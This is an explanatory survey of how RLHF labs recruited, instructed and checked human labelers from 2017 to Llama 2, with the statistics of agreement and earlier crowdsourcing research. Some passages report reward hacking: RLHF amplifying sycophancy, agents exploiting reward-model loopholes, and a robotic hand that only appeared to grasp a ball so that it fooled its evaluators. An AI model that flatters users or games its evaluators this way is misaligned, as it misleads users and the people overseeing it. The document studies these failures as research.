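# What RLHF teams reported about managing labelers, from 2017 to Llama 2

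## What labelers do in RLHF and how their agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it when they cannot write down what they want as a formula, such as what makes a summary good. A reader who sees two summaries of the same post can usually say which is better. Judging is far easier than producing, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as one of the main reasons the method works. Most of the judges are paid workers, whom papers call contractors, crowdworkers, annotators or raters. Here, "labeler" means anyone paid to judge or write model outputs.

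### From a choice between two outputs to a trained model

In RLHF, labelers compare a model's outputs. Developers then train a second model to predict the labelers' choices, and finally train the original model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed this procedure on computer games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and later teams applied it to text.

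The second model, the reward model, exists because people are slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, over what can be thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues collected human judgments on less than 1% of what their systems did, and the reward model supplied the rest. It takes an output and returns a single number, r. Developers tie these numbers to the labelers' choices with an old statistical formula, the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores counts:

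P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each option a 50% probability of being chosen, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option 73% and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The formula does not distinguish accidental choices from considered ones. Christiano and colleagues allowed for accidents by assuming that labelers answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip, so no predicted probability could exceed 95%.

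In the last step, the original model writes an output, the reward model scores it in place of the labelers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's summarization team (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) also subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its starting version. The penalty keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

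Teams usually repeat the process with new outputs from the improved model. In online collection, labels arrive continuously while the model trains on them, as in the 2017 experiments. In batch collection, labelers complete a large round and the developers retrain the model before the next round. Stiennon and colleagues switched to batches as part of an effort to get better labels.

### What a shared mistake does

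Some kinds of labeling error harm a model much more than others. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 artificial items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels, and trained a neural network on part of the result. When the errors were random, the network mostly did not learn them, and it scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated annotator overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too. If the overuse was heavy enough, testing the network against the same annotator's labels overstated its performance.

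A classifier makes its errors on whatever inputs it receives, but RLHF training searches for answers that earn high reward, so the model learns to produce more of whatever the reward model overvalues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model flatters the user in 10% of its answers, and that labelers would pick a flattering answer over an honest one 73% of the time, which leads the reward model to score it one point higher. In an idealized version of the training step, the odds of flattery grow by a factor of e^b, where b measures how heavily the developers weight reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Flattery rises to 23% of answers at b = 1 and 69% at b = 3, even though the labelers' preference stays the same.

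Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a trait more common when the trait is correlated with high reward among the starting model's own answers. The very highest scores matter more as optimization pressure grows. They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. Picking the best-scoring of many answers then made agreement more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the others. The evidence linking this effect to labelers is weaker, because the proof that their bias produces a biased reward assumes unlimited data, and the experiment measured reward models, not the people who had supplied the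 comparisons.

A reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, and it overvalues some outputs because of errors that don't come from labelers. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized hard enough against an early reward model, its scores ended up opposite to labelers' preferences. They found this out by showing the outputs to labelers again. That check fails when the outputs fool the labelers too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) cites a case from OpenAI's early work in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

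### Comparisons and demonstrations

Most labels in RLHF are comparisons, in which labelers judge which of two or more outputs is better. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues also let labelers call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. They preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people found comparisons easier in some domains and the reward model learned just as well from them. Other teams asked how much better one output was, on a scale of eight or nine points. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so it forces a choice. Anthropic used one in its early work but, as Lambert notes, reduced each answer to A or B for training. Because comparisons are relative, the preferred output may still be wrong.

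A demonstration is an answer that a labeler writes for the model to imitate. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the model on demonstrations before they collected any comparisons for it to learn from. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, lists three steps, starting with demonstrations and treating the comparisons and the reward model as a single step. Poor demonstrations damage the model because imitation pushes it toward every example in the set, good or bad.

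### Measuring agreement

There is no answer key for which output is "better", so teams check labels by having two people judge the same items and measuring the agreement rate, the share of items on which they make the same choice. Agreement between labelers shows whether they understand the task the same way, while agreement between labelers and researchers shows whether the labelers understand it as the researchers meant it. Labelers can agree perfectly with each other and still produce data that is wrong for its purpose, for example if they all pick the longer summary and the researchers all pick the more accurate one. The rate also depends on which comparisons are counted. Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison on which either person was indifferent, which probably removes many of the hardest ones.

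Two people who never read the outputs will also agree now and then. With two options they match on half the items by luck, with four on a quarter, and with k options on 1/k. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, set out the usual correction:

chance-corrected agreement = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the agreement rate and c is the rate expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Random choice scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

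Suppose two labelers judge 100 items and agree on 60. If each item had two options, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance. They exceeded that by 10 out of a possible 50, so their agreement corrected for chance is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. If each item had four options, they would be expected to agree on only 25 by chance, and exceeding that by 35 out of a possible 75 gives (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.47. A pair with two options would need to agree on about 73 items to reach the same score. For two options, the formula simplifies to 2p − 1, where p is the share of items they agree on, so 70% agreement gives 0.40 and 80% gives 0.60.

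Setting c to 1/k assumes that someone who guesses picks every option equally often. That is reasonable for two outputs in shuffled order, but not where one answer is much more common than the others. Artstein and Poesio describe annotators who sort utterances into statements and requests when 95% are statements. Annotators who guessed at random in that proportion would agree 90.5% of the time. Observed agreement of 90% is therefore slightly below chance, but the uniform formula gives it a score of 0.80. Labels such as "harmful" and "not harmful" can have the same problem when most outputs are harmless. Unused options also inflate the score. If labelers use only three points of a nine-point scale, 60% agreement gives 0.55 instead of 0.40. Two other coefficients, Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa, estimate c from the labelers' actual choices, but they require the full counts as well as the agreement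 rate.

No agreement coefficient can show that labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. In RLHF, this does more harm than random carelessness, which lowers the agreement rate, because a taste that all labelers share raises the rate and is learned by the reward model. Many in the field took a kappa above 0.8 as a guarantee of good data, but in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, results could be misleading even above that level when the features were only weakly related to the labels. They advised researchers to look for patterns in the disagreements instead of relying on one number.

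More recent work questions whether a label always records a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no settled view on the values in question and form one on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistencies leaned in particular directions rather than canceling out, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions also shift the same labeler's judgments. How a lab finds its labelers largely determines who sets those conditions.

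### Three ways of hiring

A lab can post small tasks on an open marketplace, the best known of which is Amazon Mechanical Turk. The lab writes the instructions, sets a price per task and can refuse work it considers bad. It does not interview workers. Anyone on the platform who meets the entry conditions can take the tasks, and workers decide which ones to do and when to stop.

A lab can also hire freelancers directly, often through a site such as Upwork, and manage them itself. The lab then chooses and trains the individuals, sees each person's record and decides whom to keep. This control takes researchers' time. Stiennon and colleagues built their own labeling website and paid by the hour regardless of how many comparisons a labeler finished, so labelers earned nothing extra by rushing. They also used labelers from two companies, Scale and Lionbridge, so a single project can combine both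 arrangements.

In a managed pool, a vendor recruits, trains and checks the workforce. The lab and the vendor agree on instructions and a contract, and the vendor decides who does the work and what they earn. Lambert describes a smaller contract of about $500,000 in which data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, when the lab and the vendor bring the labelers' judgments into line with what the lab wants, and the lab should expect to discard more of the data from this period. Vendors book their people weeks or months ahead, so a lab can't just delay a round until its next model is ready. This is one practitioner's account of a booming market, and labs may have gotten different terms in 2019 or 2021.

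The labs' own reports on this work appeared in the following order:

- 2017: Christiano and colleagues have contractors compare short clips of games and simulated robots.
- 2018: Ibarz and colleagues, from OpenAI and DeepMind, add demonstrations to comparisons in Atari games.
- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI apply the method to language models and get summaries that mostly copy.
- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues train labelers closely and track their agreement with researchers.
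- 2021: Wu and colleagues at OpenAI extend the summarization work to whole books.
- 2021: Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI publish GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written by contractors.
- 2021: Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI publish WebGPT, for which labelers compare answers that a model has researched on the web.
- 2022: Ouyang and colleagues hire about 40 contractors by a screening test.
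- 2022: Bai and colleagues at Anthropic have crowdworkers converse with a model and choose between its replies.
- 2022: Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind have raters judge the dialogue model Sparrow against written rules.
- 2023: Touvron and colleagues at Meta collect more than a million comparisons for Llama 2.

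## What research on paid annotation had found before 2017, and whether the labs cited it

Researchers had studied labelers for decades before the first RLHF paper. Statisticians studied disagreements between doctors about the same patient, and linguists studied annotators who marked up text. From about 2008, many studies examined Mechanical Turk, where Amazon claimed to have more than 100,000 workers in over 100 countries by March 2007. Most of this research assumed that each item had a right answer. RLHF comparisons often lack one, so the findings that depend least on that assumption apply best to RLHF.

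### Making careless answers more work

Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, tested whether anonymous workers could give useful opinions. They paid workers 5 cents to rate a Wikipedia article on a seven-point scale and write how it could be improved. Within two days, 58 workers supplied 210 ratings of 14 articles. These ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with ratings by experienced Wikipedia administrators, but with so few articles, that could still be chance (p = 0.07).

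Of the 210 comments, 102 were empty, unconstructive or pasted from one article to the next. Workers finished 64 of the ratings in under a minute, probably less time than it takes to read an article. Payment per task rewards this behavior, but just eight workers accounted for 73% of the responses that the researchers flagged as suspect.

In a second experiment, workers had to count the article's references, images and sections and summarize its content in four to six keywords before rating its quality. Answering honestly required them to examine much of what they needed to judge quality, and inventing plausible answers took about as much effort as finding the real ones. Useless comments fell from 48.6% to 2.5%, and the median time per article rose from 1 minute 30 seconds to 4 minutes 6 seconds. The correlation with the administrators' ratings rose to 0.66.

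The drop in useless comments is too large to be luck, but its cause is less certain. Kittur and colleagues ran the two experiments one after the other instead of assigning workers at random, and they also changed the rating questions between them. If the eight worst workers didn't come back, their absence would explain part of the improvement. The higher correlation is weak evidence, since two samples of 14 articles can easily differ by that much.

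This design can work for collecting opinions, because only the preliminary questions need right answers. A lab could ask labelers to name the main point of a post before they choose between two summaries of it. The added questions nearly tripled the time the Wikipedia task took.

### Several non-experts against one expert

Even careful workers may lack an expert's skill. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) measured how many such workers it takes to match an expert. They collected ten labels per item on Mechanical Turk for five language tasks that already had expert labels. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

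| Task | Labels | Cost | Ten workers pooled | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 7,000 | $2.00 | 0.694 correlation with experts | 0.603 for one expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 300 | $0.20 | 0.952 correlation with earlier ratings | 0.958 in an earlier study of ten people |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 8,000 | $8.00 | 89.7% correct | 91% to 96% agreement between experts |
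| Say which of two events came first | 4,620 | $13.86 | 94% correct | No expert figure for this version |
| Pick the meaning of "president" | 1,770 | $1.76 | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best automatic system |

A single worker was clearly worse than an expert at judging emotion in headlines, with a correlation of 0.433. Averaging four workers was enough to match one expert overall, but anger needed only two, surprise needed nine, and even ten were not enough for fear. In the "president" task, the pooled workers disagreed with the expert label on one item out of 177, by nine votes to one, and the expert label turned out to be wrong.

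Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict emotions from the words in a headline. For five of the seven ratings, a program that learned from one worker label per headline did better on average than one that learned from a single expert. They suggested that each expert had a consistent slant, while the worker labels came from several people whose slants partly canceled out. That would fit Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, in which consistent bias did more damage than random error. But the program learned from only 100 headlines and predicted poorly with either kind of label, so the comparison is weak evidence.

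In all five tasks, labelers gave a multiple-choice answer or a number, usually about a short text. Pooling is less certain to help when labelers must check a long answer on a subject none of them knows.

### When another label is worth paying for

Pooling costs money that could buy labels for new items instead. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when each purchase makes sense. Suppose that an item has two possible labels and that each of three labelers is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

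P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

For a larger odd number of labelers, the calculation adds up the chances of every result in which the right labels outnumber the wrong ones.

| One labeler is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Extra labels help most when labelers are moderately reliable. When labelers are right 90% of the time, labels after the third add little, and when they are right 60% of the time, each extra label helps only slightly. When they are right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

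Labelers also differ in skill. If their accuracies are p − d, p and p + d, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³ + 2pd² − d². With accuracies of 65%, 70% and 75%, the majority is right about 78.5% of the time, which is better than the best labeler. With accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90%, it is right only 80% of the time, so the lab would do better to use the best labeler alone. When p is 70%, the best labeler is more accurate than the majority once d exceeds about nine points. Finding the best labeler requires measuring accuracy, which is one reason for screening tests.

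Sheng and colleagues then simulated noisy labelers on 12 datasets and trained classifiers on the results. When new items were free, whether it was better to label new items or get more labels for the same ones depended on how noisy the labels were and how many items the classifier already had. On a mushroom dataset, relabeling produced the better classifier with 100 items and labelers who were right 60% of the time, but labeling new items did with 50 items and labelers who were right 80% of the time. When an item cost three times as much as a label and labelers were right 60% of the time, majority voting over five labels per item did better than labeling more items once each on 11 datasets and equally well on the other.

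In RLHF, the model writes new outputs at almost no cost, so labeling more items is generally better than labeling the same items repeatedly, unless the labels are very noisy. The rate at which labelers agree gives a rough estimate of the noise. If two labelers are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 70% agreement implies that each is right about 82% of the time. A majority of three such labelers would be right about 91% of the time.

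Relabeling every item equally would be wasteful, so Sheng and colleagues tested ways to choose which items to relabel. When they requested more labels wherever the existing ones were most evenly split, most of the new labels went to a few noisy items, and items whose first labelers had agreed on the wrong answer were never relabeled. A better method combined an estimate of the label's uncertainty with the classifier's own uncertainty. At 60% labeler accuracy, it raised average classifier accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

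These calculations assume independent errors, but Sheng and colleagues expected real labelers to make correlated ones. This matters for RLHF because majority voting can strengthen a bias that most labelers share. Suppose that labelers are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the items, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where the worse answer is more flattering. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raises accuracy on the ordinary items to 97% and lowers it on the flattering ones to 22%. Overall accuracy rises from 78% to 82%, even though the bias has become stronger. A reward model trained on these votes would learn to favor flattery more than one trained on single labels.

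### Estimating each labeler's errors

A majority vote counts a careless labeler as much as a careful one. Working with patient records, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate each rater's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. Their model gives each item a hidden true category and each rater a table of how likely that rater is to choose each category, given the true one.

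Expectation-maximization (EM), which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", alternates between estimating the raters' error rates and the true categories. It can start by measuring how often each rater disagrees with the majority vote. It then recalculates the likely true categories, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

Their data came from five anaesthetists who graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them graded every patient three times, several weeks apart. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyzed these grades with a newer version of the model. It estimated that the anaesthetist who graded three times gave the correct grade to about 86% of true grade 1 patients and put another 10% in grade 2. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model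 gave a single grade a probability of nearly 100%. For one of the others, it gave grade 2 a probability of 60% and grade 1 40%. Pullin and colleagues warn that the EM version tends to be overconfident and can estimate the chance of an error as exactly zero.

The model also assumes that raters err independently once the true category is fixed. *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980) gives reason to doubt this. Ten anaesthetists judged fitness for surgery from the data of 200 patients, and the study found clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with each other. If a large cluster shares a mistaken standard, the model can treat that cluster's judgments as correct and classify the raters who disagree as unreliable.

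Snow and colleagues reduced this risk by measuring workers against a small set of expert labels. In the simplest form of their method, the vote of a worker who is right with probability a is weighted by log(a / (1 − a)). The weight is 2.20 for a worker at 90% and 0.41 for one at 60%, so one worker at 90% outvotes five at 60%. A worker at 50% has no influence, and the votes of a worker below 50% count in reverse. A fuller version, which allowed for each worker's bias toward particular answers, raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on the ordering of events.

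The first RLHF paper contained a very simple relative of these models. When Christiano and colleagues assumed that labelers answer at random 10% of the time, they turned a predicted probability P into 0.05 + 0.9P. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use the same form but give each person their own level of attentiveness, η:

P(person picks A) = 1/2 + η(P − 1/2)

η ranges from 0, for a labeler who chooses at random, to 1, for one who pays full attention. Setting η = 0.9 for everyone gives the 2017 assumption, under which the reward model is trained as if diligent and careless labelers were equally reliable.

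Cai and Li designed their method for chatbot users who choose between two replies. Gold tasks don't suit these users, because the company can't decide what they ask or make them answer twice. Instead, the replies come from two models of different strength, and attentive users should pick the stronger one more often. If attentive users pick it 70% of the time, a user who picks it 60% of the time has an η of 0.5. Cai and Li would estimate the 70% separately, from a few tens of comparisons labeled by engineers or language experts. The method would wrongly rate a careful user as careless if that user preferred the weaker model's style.

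### Gold tasks, feedback and training

Gold tasks directly measure workers' attention and skill, but they also teach workers to expect the answers that come up most often. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring Quality in Crowdsourced Search Relevance Evaluation*, had workers judge how well search results matched a query, and varied the mix of correct answers in the gold tasks. Workers were most accurate, both individually and by majority vote, when each answer came up equally often. In RLHF, gold comparisons in which the longer output always wins could teach labelers to prefer length.

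Writing gold tasks by hand is slow, and workers on a large job start to recognize them. In *Programmatic Gold*, Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues (2011) generated them by taking items with known correct answers and adding the kinds of errors workers often missed. Workers who missed an added error received feedback on it. The same method would work for summaries, where a researcher can change a date or a name, but it can't produce a right answer to a question of taste.

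Workers can also get feedback on work that has no single right answer. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (2012), Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues asked workers to write reviews of products they owned. One group received no immediate feedback, one assessed its own reviews, and one received comments from an expert. Workers in both assessment groups wrote better reviews and improved over time. The expert's comments also led workers to revise more, but self-assessment achieved much of the benefit without an expert. Writing a review is more like writing a demonstration than choosing between two outputs, so the study is better evidence about feedback on demonstrations than on comparisons.

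In *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) compared managing people with correcting their data, using tasks that required subjective judgments of varying difficulty. Screening workers for the relevant aptitudes and training them improved accuracy more than a standard statistical incentive scheme did. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the choice an RLHF team faces between hiring carefully and collecting more labels from whoever is available. But it scored workers against a reference answer, and a screening test of that kind selects people who already agree with whoever wrote the reference.

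### Disagreement as information

Linguists had long treated disagreement as a fault in the instructions that discussion could repair. *OntoNotes: The 90% Solution* (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006) describes this process for word meanings. Two annotators labeled the meaning of a word in a sample of sentences. If they agreed less than 90% of the time, linguists revised the list of meanings and the annotators tried again. This corrects vague definitions, but it can also raise agreement by merging meanings that are hard to tell apart, even when the difference is real.

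In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) disputed the assumption behind this practice. They argued that many items have no single correct label and that disagreement often shows which sentences are ambiguous or which categories overlap. More detailed guidelines may then suppress useful information instead of removing mistakes. They proposed giving each item to many people and keeping the distribution of their answers. Inattention can also cause disagreement, so this method needs a separate way to identify careless workers.

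Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, separate these cases more finely. They reviewed 132 publications from 1972 to 2026 and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They name five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. All five can appear in the finished data as labels that don't match the expected answer, but they often need different remedies. For example, retraining a labeler may fix an error but won't help when the item lacks the information needed to label it.

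The review also finds that annotation teams still rely on agreement as their main sign of quality, despite its known limits. Harvey and colleagues note that agreement may not mean much for judgments of preference. They report that few of the practices researchers have proposed are widely used and, citing an earlier survey, that many papers don't describe their annotation process at all. Poor uptake of this research is therefore common across the field. The interviews cover a small sample of North American researchers and can't show what happens inside a commercial vendor.

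### The worker's side of the market

Most of these studies took the buyer's view and treated a bad label as the worker's failure. Kittur and colleagues, for example, did not pay for responses they considered invalid and rejected. Irani and Silberman (2013), in *Turkopticon*, described a tool that let workers on Mechanical Turk review buyers, including how fairly they accepted or refused work. Amazon showed buyers each worker's approval rate, but workers had no comparable record of buyers.

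In *The Future of Crowd Work* (2013), Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues asked what would make crowd work a job people would want for their children. They linked the quality of the output to working conditions such as pay, feedback and the chance to build a career. A worker who expects an unexplained rejection has good reason to prefer quick, safe tasks over difficult ones that require judgment. The 2008 quality controls could detect the resulting carelessness but did not address its cause.

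### How the findings could reach the labs

Citations in the RLHF papers show only some of what the labs knew of this work, because machine learning papers have little space for labeling procedures and a team can learn a method from a colleague or a supplier. The Llama 2 paper cites older work by the statistician Kilem Gwet, whose coefficient Touvron and colleagues used to calculate agreement in their human evaluation. That citation shows that the team knew about the statistics of agreement, but not whether it knew how to recruit or train labelers.

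Commercial vendors were involved in crowdsourcing research from early on. Brendan O'Connor, who co-wrote the 2008 study of non-experts, worked at Dolores Labs, a crowdsourcing company that supported the research and later became CrowdFlower. Both papers on gold tasks came from CrowdFlower. A lab that bought labels from a company with such methods could benefit from them without reading a paper, and Scale, which supplied labelers to OpenAI in 2019, used gold tasks of its own. The methods could plausibly have reached labs through vendors, but this doesn't show where Scale got the idea.

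In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued that training AI on human judgments raises questions about people that machine learning researchers are poorly equipped to answer. They proposed experiments in which people play the part of the AI, mainly to test debate, a method in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. They wanted to know whether researchers could tell good judges from bad ones, whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, and whether training improves it. Four years earlier, Mitra and colleagues had tested screening and training workers on simpler tasks.

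Irving also co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper on RLHF for language models and DeepMind's Sparrow paper. Askell co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's 2022 paper on its dialogue assistant. So the people who had called for social scientists went on to work on these systems at three of the four labs. This doesn't show that any of the teams had read or cited the 2008 Mechanical Turk studies.

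## 2017–2018: contractors judge games and simulated robots

The first RLHF labelers watched two clips of a video game or a simulated robot, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. Paul Christiano later told TIME that his team chose games and simulated robots because reinforcement learning already worked best there. The team hoped to move on to goals that are harder to define. His co-author Dario Amodei gave two examples, carrying on a conversation and being an effective personal assistant, in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*.

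Christiano and colleagues hid each game's score from the learning system but used it to check how well the system played. They also wrote a program that labeled clips perfectly by always choosing the one with more points. They could then judge the human labels against these synthetic ones, but no comparable standard exists for the quality of a summary.

### The contractors' task

Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, opened a link at roughly the agreed time and judged one pair of clips after another. For each task, they received a sentence or two on what counted as good. In Pong, knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle was good, and letting it past the player's own paddle was bad. For a simulated robot called Hopper, contractors judged first how well a particular joint moved to the right, and used the joint's height to break ties.

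Contractors had to judge only what they saw in the clip and ignore how the player got into that situation. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes, because a short clip often doesn't show what a game is about. If the server ran out of clips for more than a couple of minutes, they messaged a team member on Slack.

Labelers took three to five seconds per answer on average. Each robot task used 700 human labels and each Atari game used 5,500, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The team chose the clip length based on how long people took to judge clips. With very short clips, labelers needed a while to understand the situation. Past a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. The team used the shortest clips for which this was true.

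Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari experiment required about $36 of labor and $25 of computing. The labor figure assumes that a person supplies about 5,000 labels in five hours at the US minimum wage, with no time for practice or waiting. At $15 an hour, the same labels would have cost $75. The team doesn't report what the contractors earned. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost about as much as labeling.

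The team describes no screening test, gold tasks or agreement rate. But they knew from the hidden score which clip had earned more points, so they could have used almost every comparison as a gold task and measured each contractor's accuracy at no extra cost.

### Why comparisons, and why some answers count as random

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than scores mainly because people gave comparisons much more consistently, especially in the robot tasks. They reported no figures on consistency.

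The team tested whether the reward model learned better from comparisons or from scores, using a program that supplied each clip's true score. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the true rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the team had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

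The assumption that labelers answer at random 10% of the time limits the effect of a labeler's mistake on the reward model. In training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. Without the assumption, a model that scores one clip eight points above another gives the lower-scoring clip a 0.03% chance of being chosen, so a labeler who presses the wrong key causes a penalty of 8.0. With a lead of 20 points, the penalty would be 20. Training could then reduce the total penalty by shrinking leads that were correct. With the assumption, every choice has a probability of at least 5%, so the penalty for a mistake never exceeds 3.0.

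### What the human labels were worth

On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels gave results similar to or slightly worse than those from 5,500 synthetic labels, and often about as good as those from 3,300. The latter comparison makes human labels about 40% less efficient than synthetic ones. This estimate is rough because each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of three runs on Atari and five on the robot tasks.

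Christiano and colleagues suggested three causes but did not measure how much each contributed: contractors made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run inconsistently, and contractors worked at uneven rates. On Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of blocks, the system trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge.

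Uneven work is a problem in online collection because training continues when the labeler stops. The team wanted many labels at the start and gradually fewer after that. If a contractor takes a long break, the system keeps training on an outdated reward model. If the contractor then labels a lot at once, too many labels cover what the system is doing at that moment. The Atari reward model used only the latest 3,000 labels, and one contractor working at the usual speed could replace them all in two and a half to just over four hours. On Hopper, the robot's progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. The Mechanical Turk studies of 2008 did not have this problem because their items stayed the same however long the workers took.

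### The authors labeled the backflips themselves

The project also trained systems on tasks that had no score. Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to label. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing a formula for a backflip, and the result was less elegant. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in the racing game Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300.

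Christiano and colleagues state that they supplied the labels for all three behaviors themselves, although the announcement credits the backflip to "a human evaluator". One of them also labeled two of the ordinary robot tasks because time was short. The researchers knew what they wanted and how the system learned, so the backflip is weak evidence of what contractors could teach. The contractors' instructions include a rule for the Enduro task, so some contractors may have tried it as well.

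Human evaluators could also be fooled. OpenAI's robotic hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, rather than by replacing the evaluators or rewriting their instructions.

### Labels from the start of training go out of date

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the beginning of training. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Early clips show a beginner's play, so the reward model learned only part of what earns points. As the system improved, it reached situations that no label covered. The labels in this test were synthetic and error-free, so better labelers would not have solved the problem. The team concluded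 that people need to keep giving feedback as the system learns.

The next project, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues' *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), also used online collection. It trained systems on nine games with up to 6,800 labels each. In the runs with human labelers, contractors judged new clips about every six hours. At that pace, a full run would take about ten days and 42 rounds of labeling. A round would average about 150 comparisons, or 12 minutes of work at the team's assumed rate of 750 labels an hour, but someone had to be available several times a day.

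To test the effect of continued labeling, Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new systems on them. The new systems did much worse on three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) than systems trained with continuing feedback. The new systems exploited loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score fell. When labeling continued, labelers saw such behavior in the clips and rated it lower, and the team found no lasting exploitation. OpenAI's first project with text, in 2019, also started by collecting labels during training.

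### Slips and shared habits in the 2018 labels

The contractors in the 2018 project had no experience with reinforcement learning and were again told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. Ibarz and colleagues report that these labelers made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons. The 2018 team kept the 2017 assumption that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the assumption implies an error rate of 5%, the low end of the reported range.

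The team added errors to synthetic labels at different rates to measure the effect of such mistakes. At the rates they had seen in people, errors made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and few comparisons give the reward model useful information. The experiment tested only accidental errors. *On the Challenges and Practices of RL from Real Human Feedback* lists what synthetic labels can miss, including fatigue, distraction, delays and inconsistency between labelers.

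Accidental errors might still explain much of the loss in 2017. When both options are equally likely to be right, an answer that is wrong 8% of the time carries at most 60% of the information of one that is always right. That would account for the 40% loss on Atari without disagreement or uneven work. The 2018 simulations make this explanation less convincing, but the two projects used different learning algorithms, and neither measured the causes separately.

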